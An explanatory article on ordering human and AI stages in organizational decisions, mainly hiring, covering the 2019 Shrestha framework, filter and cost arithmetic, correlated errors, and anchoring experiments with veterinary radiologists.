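# Sequential decision making between humans and AI in organizations: who goes first, and what is handed over

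## What are the two orders, and which conditions are said to favour each?

In sequential decision making between humans and AI, a person and an AI system each handle part of one decision, and the second works with whatever the first hands over. Recruitment is the usual example, since many firms have software read résumés before a person does. The idea comes from research on organization design, the part of management studies that deals with who does which part of a task and who may overrule whom. In the earlier papers, "AI" mostly means software that learns from past records to make a prediction, such as how well an applicant would do in a job. By 2026 the word also covers language models, which take instructions and can answer in ordinary sentences.

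Suppose a company has one vacancy and two thousand applications. Software can go first, scoring every application against the job description and passing the best thirty to a manager, who interviews a few people and hires one. Or the manager can go first by naming five people they already have in mind, and the software can use everything on record about them (test results, past projects, how long people with similar careers tended to stay) to estimate which of them would do best. The manager makes the final choice in the first order, while the software makes it, or all but makes it, in the second.

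A stage is a step carried out by a person or an AI system, and a handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. The earlier stage is upstream and the later one is downstream. In an AI-to-human sequence, the AI acts first and a person decides on what it passes on. In a human-to-AI sequence, the person acts first and the AI evaluates the options or completes the decision. A filter is a stage that removes options before later stages see them. Both first stages in the example are filters, and the manager's is arguably harsher, since nobody outside the manager's five even gets a score. A filter can make a false rejection, removing someone who should have stayed, or a false acceptance, keeping someone who should have gone. An interview may still catch a false acceptance, but it can't catch a false rejection because the rejected person is never interviewed.

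The AI can also go first without rejecting any applicants. If the manager reads its verdict on an applicant before forming a view, the AI serves as a first opinion. The risk is anchoring, in which an answer seen early influences a later judgment. If the manager writes down a view before reading the verdict, the AI serves as a second opinion. In either order, the manager may accept the AI's answer when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. Either the AI or the manager may also pass a case to the other instead of deciding it, which is called deferral. The company will find out how applicants turn out only if it hires them. Statisticians use the term selective labels for this situation, in which outcomes can be observed only for the cases an earlier decision let through.

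### The 2019 framework

In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019) named the two orders and compared them with the alternatives. According to the University of Lausanne, the article was among the ten most cited recent articles in its journal, *California Management Review*, in the journal's 2021 data.

Shrestha and colleagues describe three categories of decision structure. In full delegation, the AI decides without a human stage. In sequential decisions, either the AI or the human goes first. In aggregated decisions, the human and the AI judge in parallel, and a rule such as voting or averaging combines their answers. They say the best structure for a given decision depends on five factors: the specificity of the search space, the interpretability of the process and its outcome, the number of alternatives,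 the speed required, and replicability.

Roughly, the specificity of the search space is how precisely someone can state in advance what would count as an option and what would make one option better than another. Pricing an airline seat on a given day has a very specific search space, while finding "a good addition to the team" has a vague one. Interpretability is whether anyone can follow how and why a decision was made, and replicability is whether the same inputs would lead to the same decision again.

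The factors rest on a comparison of what people and AI are each good at, which Shrestha laid out in a talk summarized by Ganpat University. People can work on loosely defined problems and learn from very little data, but they are slow, and when they face many alternatives they tend to consider only a few. AI, as the talk described it, is fast and can handle many alternatives, but it needs a mathematical formulation of the objective and a large amount of data, which someone has to label at considerable expense. Deep learning systems, which are built from many layers of artificial neurons, are also hard to interpret, and making them easier to interpret tends to reduce their accuracy.

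*A Contingent Approach to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Carpanese, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, describes each of the decision structures in the article. The table follows its account of full delegation and the two sequences.

| Factor | Full delegation | AI-to-human sequence | Human-to-AI sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the search space | Specific and restricted | Specific | Specific |
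| Interpretability | Matters less than accurate prediction | Higher than under full delegation | Depends on whether a person reviews the AI's evaluation |
| Number of alternatives | Large | Large, more than people could handle alone | Small, since a person has to assemble the set |
| Speed | Critical; a human stage would cause harmful delay | Slower than full delegation | Slower if a person reviews the result |
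| Replicability | Desirable | Lower | Lower if a person reviews the result |

The argument for letting the AI go first is mainly that there can be more options than people can read. According to the talk, people shorten such a list by ignoring most of it, perhaps with a bias in what they ignore. If the AI shortens it instead, a person can apply judgment and knowledge of the context to what remains. Shrestha's examples in the talk were health monitoring, hiring (Google and its millions of résumés), and idea contests, in which a company posts a problem on a platform and thousands of people send in solutions. Having a person make the final choice makes the process slower and less replicable, presumably because two managers can read the same shortlist and choose differently, but it means someone can give reasons for the choice.

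Shrestha and colleagues warn that in this order the AI may eliminate eligible options and so hide them from the people downstream. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes the same problem in a model of a hiring procedure, where an AI ranking with a cut-off comes before a selection meeting, interviews and a final decision. The AI's judgment alone eliminates candidates below the cut-off. People exercise real judgment in the later rounds, but only over the candidates who remain. I think this also somewhat reduces the claimed gain in interpretability.

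The manager can explain why one of the thirty got the job, but that explanation doesn't cover the other 1,970 applicants, who were eliminated before the manager evaluated anyone.

Under the same framework, a person should go first when a few options are already credible and telling them apart takes more data than a person can process. In the talk's football example, people who know the game identify a small set of players worth buying, and software then analyses how well and how consistently each performed in past matches. Selectors use the results to make the final pick, so this is strictly a human-to-AI-to-human sequence. Interpretability in this order depends on whether a person returns after the AI's evaluation, but this extra stage takes time and makes the decision harder to replicate.

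When people go first, the options are also limited to what they can survey. Carpanese reports a further worry that an AI working on human choices may amplify the bias in them, whether discrimination, favouritism or systematic error. If the scouts never look at small clubs, match data on the players they chose will not reveal the omission, and the statistics may well make the list look more objective than it is.

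The article's examples of full delegation are dynamic pricing and fraud detection, where the objective is easy to define and waiting for a person would do harm. Yet *Augmenting organizational decision-making with deep learning algorithms* (Shrestha, Krishna and von Krogh, 2020) describes fraud detection as an AI-to-human sequence, in which software picks out suspicious transactions and managers decide what to do about them. Both descriptions could be true of one bank if software blocks a payment at once and an employee later decides what happens to the account, so one has to specify the decision as well as the task. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) makes a finer division into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with possible controls after the last two, and lets people and AI share any of them. In the bank, the software's alert triggers the employee's decision, while blocking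 the payment is a separate decision and execution.

Carpanese makes little use of the five factors in arguing for aggregated decisions. The example is Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm that in effect gave an algorithm called VITAL a seat on its board. VITAL assessed the quantitative data on a possible investment, and the human members weighed ethics, reputation and other matters that are hard to quantify. Since the AI doesn't build on the humans' choices, it has less opportunity to amplify their biases.

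### Same task or different tasks

These arrangements differ in more than order. In 2021 Phanish Puranam, who works on organization design at INSEAD, proposed a typology based on whether the human and AI work in sequence or in parallel, and whether they perform the same task or different ones. It has six configurations, two parallel and four sequential, because either party can go first when they work in sequence.

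*Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti, Shrestha and Puranam, 2023) uses hiring to show that an AI and people can perform different tasks or the same one. If the AI screens résumés and people interview the candidates who pass, the tasks are different. If the AI and a manager each judge whether to hire the candidate, and a rule combines their verdicts, they perform the same task, and the paper calls the pair an ensemble. An ensemble improves accuracy when errors cancel. If one party overestimates a candidate and the other underestimates the same candidate, the average is closer to the truth than at least one of their estimates, and sometimes closer than both. This can work even when the AI is the weaker judge, but the two must err differently. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that the success of independent human-AI aggregation appears to depend on uncorrelated decisions.

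Choudhary and colleagues point out that an ensemble has the further advantage of being easy to reverse. Both parties judge every case, so the organization can always see how accurate each would have been alone. A company that filters has no such record for the people it filtered out, which affects what it can learn later. The VITAL example is not an ensemble in this sense, because the algorithm and the board members looked at different things. The 2019 category of aggregated decisions seems to include two arrangements that Puranam's typology separates.

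The typology needs no separate category for decision rights, because a right to accept or reject the other party's output can be treated as the last place in the sequence. A manager who may veto the software's choice acts after the software. This seems right for a single proposal, but less so when the software filters candidates. The manager in the example has full authority over the thirty candidates the software passes on, but cannot hire any of the 1,970 it filtered out.

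People seem to care about going last. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) frequently described workflows in which AI completes large parts of an activity while people keep authority at the important decision points. The paper separates execution (how much of the task the AI performs) from collaboration (how far the person stays involved) and leadership (how far the AI directs the activity). A person can therefore be involved at every step while the AI leads. A manager who conducts thirty careful interviews from a list that software drew up is at least partly in that position.

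In *Effective human–AI work design for collaborative decision-making*, Jain, Garg and Khera (2022) used a situational survey to ask how people would feel about working in each of these configurations. The survey covered trust, role clarity (understanding what the job expects of the person as opposed to the AI) and preferred feedback style. Carpanese reports that trust was lowest where the AI performs a task first and a person then repeats it as a check. Roles were clearest where the two work in parallel on different tasks, and were also clear where the AI goes first and the person does something different with its output. Feedback preferences did not vary.

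INSEAD Knowledge's *Better Human-AI Collaboration May Depend on Workflow Design* describes a very similar survey with matching results. Its 257 respondents, mostly rank-and-file employees of large organizations in India, each read about one of the six configurations, some with a human colleague in place of the algorithm. Trust in the algorithm was nearly the same in every configuration except the one where a person second-guesses it on the same task. Respondents trusted a human colleague in that position no more than they trusted the AI, which suggests that the problem is the checking arrangement itself. Jain and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and found no configuration in which respondents trusted an AI colleague less than a human one.

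Respondents in both surveys were answering about imagined jobs, and neither survey measured the quality of the decisions. Low trust may even be useful in someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Carpanese also matches the 2019 framework's AI-to-human sequence with the configuration that scored lowest on trust, which doesn't fit a manager who interviews a shortlist, because the manager isn't repeating the software's work. Choudhary and colleagues' division treats screening and interviewing as different tasks, so the configuration with high role clarity is a better match. The low trust score applies to cases like a loan officer who re-examines each application that software has already judged.

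### What the framework leaves undecided

The framework is based on reasoning about the respective strengths of people and AI, rather than on a finding that one order produced better decisions than the other in organizations. This is normal for the field. Of the 27 works Carpanese reviewed on fitting AI to the circumstances of a decision, 12 were theoretical studies, 7 were qualitative studies, 5 were practitioners' reports and only 3 were quantitative studies.

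Its factors can also conflict. In hiring, a pool of two thousand applications favours putting the AI first, as does the wish to treat like applicants alike (replicability). But a vague criterion such as "good colleague" favours human judgment, as does the need to tell rejected applicants why. The advice to managers, as Carpanese quotes it, is to map the five factors to the strengths and weaknesses of each party. The advice includes no weights, so two sensible managers could use the same factors and choose different structures.

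A more basic problem with the table is that only roughly one of its five factors helps decide who goes first, namely whether the list of alternatives is too long for people to read. Specificity has the same value in all three columns, so it can't help choose between the orders. It bears on whether the AI can take a stage at all. Speed, interpretability and replicability mostly separate structures that end with a person from those that don't. They bear on whether to have a human stage after the AI, but they don't settle the order, because a human-to-AI sequence can also end with a person.

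Later work adds considerations that the five factors omit, most obviously the harm a mistake could do. In June 2026 MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, sorted decisions by ambiguity and risk, and recommended automation for those that are low on both. The centre puts well-defined decisions where errors would be serious in a separate class, whereas specificity alone would not distinguish them from other well-defined decisions.

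Another omission is how much the two parties' information overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the benefit of AI assistance into two opposing parts:

benefit of assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is what the AI's information adds to the decision beyond what the person already knows. The penalty is the loss from the person's imperfect use of that information. One example is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as though they were independent. If the software and the manager have read the same résumé, the software's high score adds little to what the manager knows, but the manager may take it as independent confirmation. In the paper's model, when overlap is high, the penalty is so large that assisting the person is never the best design, and the best design switches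 directly from a person alone to an AI alone. The result concerns advice, not filters, but it applies to any sequence in which the manager sees the scores along with the shortlist. It is also a reason to prefer stages that draw on different information, such as a résumé screen followed by an interview.

The kind of task may matter too. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) cites evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues that human-AI teams tend to do worse on decision tasks and better on creative ones. It also allows for an adversarial AI that offers critical counterarguments. This would be a human-to-AI sequence that the 2019 article doesn't describe. The AI would argue against the manager's favourite of the five candidates, rather than score them or pick one, and the decision would go back to the manager.

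### Which contrasts survive in 2026

The most outdated part of the framework is its premise that AI needs a tightly specified problem. That was fair for the technology its authors had in mind. Shrestha, Krishna and von Krogh limited their 2020 paper to supervised learning, in which software learns from past examples to predict a known target from a set of features. In fraud detection, the features include the amount and location of a payment, and the target is whether the payment was fraudulent. Somebody has to choose the target and find labelled examples before the software can learn. This is a serious obstacle in hiring, because a firm may have no agreed record of who turned out to be a good hire.

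By 2023, Choudhary and colleagues had stressed that machine learning requires much less prior knowledge of a problem's structure than older, rule-based AI did, though they left generative AI out of their argument. Language models require even less. A recruiter can describe the job in a paragraph and ask for a ranking of candidates, without supplying a formula or labelled examples from the firm. MIT CISR describes a modest example at One NZ, where marketers ask for a customer segment in their own words and an AI agent turns the request into a database query. The time needed to create an audience fell by sixty percent.

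Specificity still matters. MIT CISR attributes the success at One NZ partly to the clarity of the decision logic and the data requirements, which is close to what one would expect from the 2019 article. Specificity used to determine whether AI could do a stage at all, but now it has more to do with whether people can tell if the AI did it well. A model will produce a ranking for "good colleague" as readily as for "has a nursing licence", but only the second ranking is easy to check. When the instructions are vague, the model has to interpret them, and the recruiter may not notice that it has done so.

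AI can still evaluate more alternatives than a person can. A manager with other work to do cannot read two thousand applications, and language models let software screen more kinds of material, such as free-text proposals and cover letters, without a purpose-built classifier. They can also generate options, which complicates the case for letting a person go first, because that case was based on the assumption that the few credible options come from people. AI is also still faster, at least at reading and ranking.

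It has become harder to judge whether an AI's decisions are interpretable. The 2019 contrast was between a person who can give reasons and a system that returns a score. If asked, a language model will give clear written reasons for each of its 1,970 rejections, and a manager could read a sample of them. But a plausible reason is not necessarily what produced the ranking, and the same is true of the reasons managers give. A reviewer can check the written reasons against the application, which wasn't possible with a bare score, but it is doubtful that they make the process interpretable in the sense the framework needs.

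The old contrast may even be misleading about replicability. A conventional trained classifier with fixed settings gives the same application the same score every time. Language models commonly generate text with some randomness, and a small change in the instructions or a new version of the model can also alter the answer. So a company can no longer assume that using AI in a stage makes the stage repeatable. To check, it would have to keep the model version and instructions fixed, run the same applications more than once, and see how many of the thirty names change.

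## How do errors and costs add up when one stage filters for the next?

A manager can use simple arithmetic to estimate how many suitable people a sequence will lose and what it will cost, which the five factors can't show. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a company that has many similar jobs to fill, and 100 of them are suitable. The AI passes 90% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones. The human is stricter and passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. Applicants need both approvals to get through. Suppose also that the AI's and the human's errors are independent, so the human's pass rate for each group is the same whether or not the AI passed the applicant.

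If the AI goes first, it passes 90 suitable and 180 unsuitable applicants. The human then passes 80% of the 90 and 10% of the 180, which leaves 72 suitable and 18 unsuitable people. If the human goes first, 80 suitable and 90 unsuitable people go on to the AI, which passes the same totals of 72 and 18. The order doesn't affect the totals here because 0.9 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.9. The company loses 28 suitable people either way, but the order changes who rejects them. The AI rejects 10 and the human 18 when the AI goes first, while the AI rejects 8 and the human 20 when the human goes first.

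Two fairly mediocre filters make quite a good one when combined. Only a third of the people the AI passes are suitable, as are a little under half of those the human would pass alone. Of the people who pass both, four in five are suitable.

### What the order does change

The order of the reviews affects their total cost. Suppose an AI review costs $0.10 and a human review costs $20. If the AI goes first, the company pays $100 for 1,000 AI reviews and $5,400 for human reviews of the 270 cases passed on, for a total of $5,500. If the human goes first, it pays $20,000 for 1,000 human reviews and $17 for AI reviews of the 170 cases passed on, for a total of $20,017.

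The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Every applicant gets the first review, and only those who pass it get the second:

cost per applicant, AI first = AI's cost + (1 − AI's rejection rate) × human's cost

cost per applicant, human first = human's cost + (1 − human's rejection rate) × AI's cost

Both lines contain the full cost of the two reviews, and they differ only in what the first stage saves by sparing the second some work. Going first, the AI saves its rejection rate times the human's cost, which is 0.73 × $20, or $14.60 per applicant. The human going first saves 0.83 × $0.10, or about eight cents. So the AI should go first if its saving is the larger one, which after rearranging means:

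AI's cost ÷ AI's rejection rate < human's cost ÷ human's rejection rate

Each side of the comparison is the average cost of rejecting one person, which is about $0.14 for the AI and about $24.10 for the human. The human rejects more people per hundred reviews, but putting the human first would save money only if an AI review cost more than $17.59. If the two reviews cost the same, the reviewer who rejects more people should go first.

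*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews operations research on such questions in general, for instance which medical or mechanical test to run next. The same rule orders any number of independent tests, a result Ünlüyurt credits to work published in 1972. With only two stages, the tests don't need to be independent, because the second stage's cost depends only on how many people the first one passes. With three or more, they do, because the third stage's cost depends on how the first two overlap. If the tests can depend on each other in any way, the problem becomes NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method finds the cheapest order quickly in every large case. Hiring stages aren't independent in the required sense, since stages that work at all tend to pass the same suitable people, so the rule is only a good guess for a long hiring process.

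The rule also ignores the cost of mistakes, which doesn't matter so far because both orders make the same number of them. A cheap AI can still be useful in second place. A company whose staff already read every application could add the AI afterwards for $17. It would remove 72 of the 90 unsuitable applicants the staff had let through, along with 8 of the 80 suitable ones. But nearly all the savings come from having the AI screen first.

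### If one approval is enough

A company that worries more about missing good people might accept anyone whom either reviewer approves. The second reviewer then sees only the applicants the first one rejected. If the AI goes first, it accepts 270 people. The human reads the other 730 and accepts 8 of the 10 who are suitable and 72 of the 720 who are not. In total, the company accepts 98 suitable people and 252 unsuitable ones, and these totals are again the same in either order. Acceptances now save the second stage work, so the stage with the lower cost divided by its acceptance rate should go first.

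| Rule | First stage | Suitable accepted | Unsuitable accepted | Human reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | AI | 72 | 18 | 270 | $5,500 |
| Both must approve | Human | 72 | 18 | 1,000 | $20,017 |
| Either is enough | AI | 98 | 252 | 730 | $14,700 |
| Either is enough | Human | 98 | 252 | 1,000 | $20,083 |

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, call the first rule a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. They were comparing whole economies. In a bureaucracy, a product idea is dropped if one bureau rejects it, while in a market another firm may still take it up. The working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), models two equally accurate screeners who judge independently. If each accepts a given project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The difference, 2p(1 − p),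 is the chance that the screeners disagree, because a polyarchy accepts a project in that case and a hierarchy rejects it. Choosing between the two systems therefore means deciding whether to accept projects on which the screeners disagree.

When good and bad projects are equally common and equal amounts are at stake, Sah and Stiglitz find that a polyarchy earns more if a screener is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. A higher share of good projects, or a larger gain from each, also favours a polyarchy. This assumes that screeners keep the same standards regardless of the projects they judge. If they set their standards to maximize profit, the conclusion can reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good, because its screeners become strict enough to keep out the bad ones and the second chance lets through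 some of the good ones they reject.

In the hiring example, the two reviewers disagree about 26 suitable people and 234 unsuitable ones. One in ten of them is suitable, the same share as among all applicants, so the disagreement doesn't change the odds that someone is suitable. Accepting these people is worthwhile only if a suitable person brings in more than nine times what an unsuitable one costs, and if the AI goes first, the gain must also cover another $9,200 in reviews. A ratio that high is plausible if a false acceptance means one wasted interview, but much less plausible if it means hiring a bad surgeon.

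### When both make the same mistake

Independence is a strong assumption. With the same four pass rates, the results can differ considerably depending on how the errors overlap. If each judged every applicant, the AI would reject 10 suitable people and the human would reject 20. If these are 30 different people, 70 suitable applicants pass both stages, and if the human's 20 include the AI's 10, 80 pass. The AI would also pass 180 unsuitable applicants and the human would pass 90. If these groups have no one in common, no unsuitable applicant gets through both stages, and if the AI's 180 include all of the human's 90, 90 get through.

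Overlap among the wrongly rejected is therefore harmless under this rule, and even slightly helpful, because the company loses one suitable person instead of two. But overlap among the wrongly accepted undermines the second check, because the human can't catch the unsuitable people the AI wrongly accepted if both make the same mistakes. At the extreme, the sequence ends with 80 suitable and 90 unsuitable people, the same result the human would have produced alone, so the AI saves money but doesn't improve the selection.

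When approval from either stage is enough, the effects are reversed. If both stages share a blind spot, the second also misses the suitable people the first one missed.

A manager can't see this in the budget, because the AI still passes 270 people and the bill is still $5,500. But the human approves 90 of the 270 under independence and 170 under complete overlap. A manager who approves nearly two thirds of the shortlist will probably conclude that the software works well.

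Human and AI errors often overlap substantially, though the amount varies. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and AI models on the same 3,957 questions, drawn from tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The human answer was right 62.5% of the time and the AI's 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent.

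Shi and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, where 0 means no association and 1 means that the errors always coincide. Applying that correlation within each group of applicants in the hiring example gives a final list of 77 suitable people and 62 unsuitable ones, instead of 72 and 18. Slightly more suitable people get through, but almost half of the list is now unsuitable. I wouldn't put weight on the exact figure, because hiring is a different task and the researchers deliberately picked datasets that models find hard, but the example shows how quickly a second check can lose its value when its errors overlap with those of the first.

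Humans and AI can make the same errors for two ordinary reasons. Both may be reading the same evidence, such as a résumé that makes a weak candidate look strong, and some cases are difficult for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in breast screening, lesions that radiologists struggle to diagnose tend to be hard for AI as well. Its source is *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether AI would catch cancers that two radiologists had both missed.

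Sometimes the errors are close to independent. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models were wrong on 33 pitches and the experts' majority vote on 52. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 19 of the same pitches, and the actual number was 20. The sample is small and comes from one field, but it is enough to show that overlap varies and needs to be measured for each task.

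A second AI is usually a worse check on the first than a person is. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. So a more accurate second model may be a less useful check on the first than a weaker one.

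Kim and colleagues also simulated the market that Sah and Stiglitz had in mind, in which an applicant rejected by one firm can apply to another. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Every firm was filling the same job, and some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for it, so not all of these rejections were errors. But applying to a second firm helps a rejected applicant less when both firms' software ranks applicants similarly.

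Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models in forecasting and social science were positively correlated. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Allowing a model to abstain may also help, though somebody still has to decide the cases it leaves. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), when two strong models had to choose between candidates and both were wrong, they made the same wrong choice more than 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. When models could abstain, agreement on errors fell below the chance level.

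### When the order changes the outcome as well

With fixed pass rates, order affects only cost, even if the errors overlap. In practice pass rates often aren't fixed, probably most often because people run out of time. Suppose the human can review only 100 applications. If the human goes first and reads 100 at random, 10 are from suitable people, and about 7 of those remain after the AI's turn. If the AI goes first and passes 270 applications, the human reads 100 of those at random, 33 of them from suitable people, and passes about 27 of the 33. That is nearly four times as many suitable people, with the same reviewers and the same accuracy.

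When the number of jobs is limited, reviewers also have to rank people instead of passing everyone who is good enough, and the last reviewer makes the final choice. Suppose there is one job and the first stage passes on two names. Ana and Ben are the top two on both lists, but the AI prefers Ana and the human prefers Ben. Ben gets the job if the AI goes first, and Ana gets it if the human does. Sah and Stiglitz add that a fixed number of places changes the standards reviewers apply. A polyarchy accepts more projects than a hierarchy at the same standard, so it has to raise its standard to accept only as many.

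A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on how much they have to read. A person who reads 1,000 applications may get tired and careless. If that lowered the human's pass rate for suitable people from 80% to 70%, the human-to-AI sequence would end with 63 suitable people instead of 72. A human who read only the 270 applications the AI had passed might be unaffected.

The mix of cases may affect even a reviewer who never tires. The AI's filtering raises the share of suitable applicants from one in ten to one in three. Sah and Stiglitz show in a worked example that a profit-maximizing screener uses a stricter standard on a worse pool, so a human who sees the AI's shortlist should relax the standard somewhat. If the human's pass rates rose to 90% for suitable applicants and 20% for unsuitable ones, the AI-to-human sequence would end with 81 suitable people and 36 unsuitable ones. The reasoning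 assumes an ideal screener, and real ones may adjust too much or not at all. Still, a company that measured its managers' accuracy on unfiltered applications shouldn't assume the same figures hold for a shortlist.

The order also matters if the second reviewer knows the first one's answer, because anchoring can then make their errors overlap. This is hard to avoid when the AI goes first, because the human sees only people the AI approved and so knows its answer even if the scores are hidden. If the human goes first, the company can at least keep the human's opinion out of the AI's input.

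Shi and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they gave people AI assistance. On questions that the AI got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly without help and 20.6% correctly when they chose from a list of the AI's suggested answers. This comparison of conditions wasn't a clean causal test, but the people with help clearly corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

Knowing that the first answer came from an AI may also make people more critical. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared an AI and a human as the first of two readers. The second readers were better at overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the AI, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had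 set, and the second readers' extra scepticism only partly made up for this.

### Whoever goes first chooses the other's problems

Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, study organizations that solve problems instead of screening people. One party attempts each problem and refers the ones it can't solve to the other. Nobody can tell who is able to solve a problem until they try it. This arrangement is closer to the rule that either approval is enough, since the second party works only on the first one's failures. As in screening, the first party's abilities determine the mix of problems the second party sees, whether the human or the AI goes first.

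Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the AI and the human can both solve 20, only the human can solve another 20, only the AI can solve 40, and neither can solve the last 20. A human who picked problems at random would solve 40% of them. If the AI goes first, it solves 60 and refers the other 40 to the human, who can solve 20 of those, or 50%. The AI removes 20 problems the human could have solved, which lowers the human's success rate, but it also removes 40 the human would have failed, which raises the rate by more. Ide and Talamàs show that, in general, referral improves the human's pool when the human is more likely to solve a problem the AI has failed than a random one.

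Sending problems to the AI first can't improve the human's pool if the human can solve everything the AI can. The AI then removes only problems the human would have solved, so those left are always harder than average. An AI-to-human sequence can still be worthwhile if the human can handle a referral faster than a new problem.

When the AI improves, the human can be needed for fewer problems yet solve more of them per hour. Suppose the AI learns to solve 4 of the problems that only the human could solve and 10 of those that neither could. It now refers 26 problems, and the human can solve 16 of them, or about 62%. An organization that compared the whole team with the AI alone would see the human's contribution fall from 20 problems in 100 to 16, and might cut staff just as their time became more productive. This result depends on the human and the AI being unable to combine partial solutions.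 If they could combine them perfectly, an AI that improved where people are stronger would take over only problems that the team was already solving with human help, and the human's time would become less valuable.

When the human goes first, the AI receives only the problems that people have failed to solve. If the AI learns to solve some problems that people can't, the improvement helps the organization more than a test on random problems would suggest, because those problems are more common among the referrals than among problems in general. In either order, organizations should test the second party on the cases it will receive.

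The model assumes that a party knows when it has failed to solve a problem, and so refers the right cases. That assumption is generous for hiring, because an AI that rejects a suitable applicant gets no signal that it has made a mistake. Deciding which individual cases to pass on is harder when the first party can be wrong without knowing it.

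## Does it matter whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's answer?

Many organizations don't let their AI reject or refer anything. A person makes every decision, but the organization still has to choose whether that person sees the AI's answer before or after forming an initial judgment.

People who see the AI's verdict first may anchor on it and accept too much of its advice. A manager who has just read "strong candidate" will probably notice strengths before weaknesses, and may stop reading once they have found enough to agree. A manager who judges first may not want to give up their own answer, and so may accept too little of the AI's advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several psychological reasons for this reluctance. People dislike abandoning something they have put work into, they favour evidence for what they already believe, and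 reopening a finished analysis takes effort. They also tend to regret a reversed decision more, even when reversing it gave a better result.

The two designs also differ in how many times the person judges the case. When the AI gives the second opinion, the person judges the case, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. When the AI gives the first opinion, the person judges only once, after seeing its answer. If the second-opinion design does better, it may be because people considered the case twice rather than because they judged it before seeing the AI's answer.

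### The first experiments

Early experiments mostly used members of the public. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave online workers a statistical risk score to help them make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and loan applicants. Almost every way of presenting the score made the predictions more accurate. But the workers could not judge their own accuracy or the score's, and they did not adjust their reliance on the score to its performance. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain from having people predict before they saw the score as marginal, and an earlier experiment led by Fogliato found no difference in performance between the two orders.

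Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had clearer results in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They tested cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In the usual versions, listed in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the person has to ask for the AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or record their own answer before seeing it. People over-relied on the AI less under cognitive forcing than when they got an explanation with its advice. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who like mental effort. The low ratings could point to a practical problem for companies, because a manager who resents having to answer first can enter anything to see the AI's answer.

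Fogliato and colleagues recruited 19 veterinary radiologists for a task close to their ordinary work. The radiologists worked at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI tool. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates with each X-ray. The other eight saw them only after recording provisional answers, which they could then change.

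The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it on 89% of findings, and those who saw its answer first agreed on 91%. The gap is small because most findings are absent from most X-rays, which leaves little to disagree about. It was wider when the AI flagged a finding as present: those who judged first marked it 65% of the time, and the others 71%.

A sharper test compares findings just below and just above 60% confidence, the threshold at which the tool flagged a finding. These findings should look much alike. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first marked 25% and 40%. They changed almost nothing after seeing the flags, so most of their 15-point jump must come from the X-rays themselves. The flag therefore probably accounts for roughly 13 points of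 the other group's 28-point jump.

This extra agreement depended little on whether the AI was right. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, against 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Among flagged findings that need immediate care, the AI-first group marked 67%, against 65% for those who judged first. The gap was larger for the other flagged findings, at 76% against 65%. People may resist anchoring when a mistake would be serious, although the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

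The group that judged first rarely changed their answers, revising only 70 of 10,560, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They also rated the AI as less useful than the AI-first group did. Yet they took no longer. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, perhaps because the AI-first group spent more time considering the AI's output.

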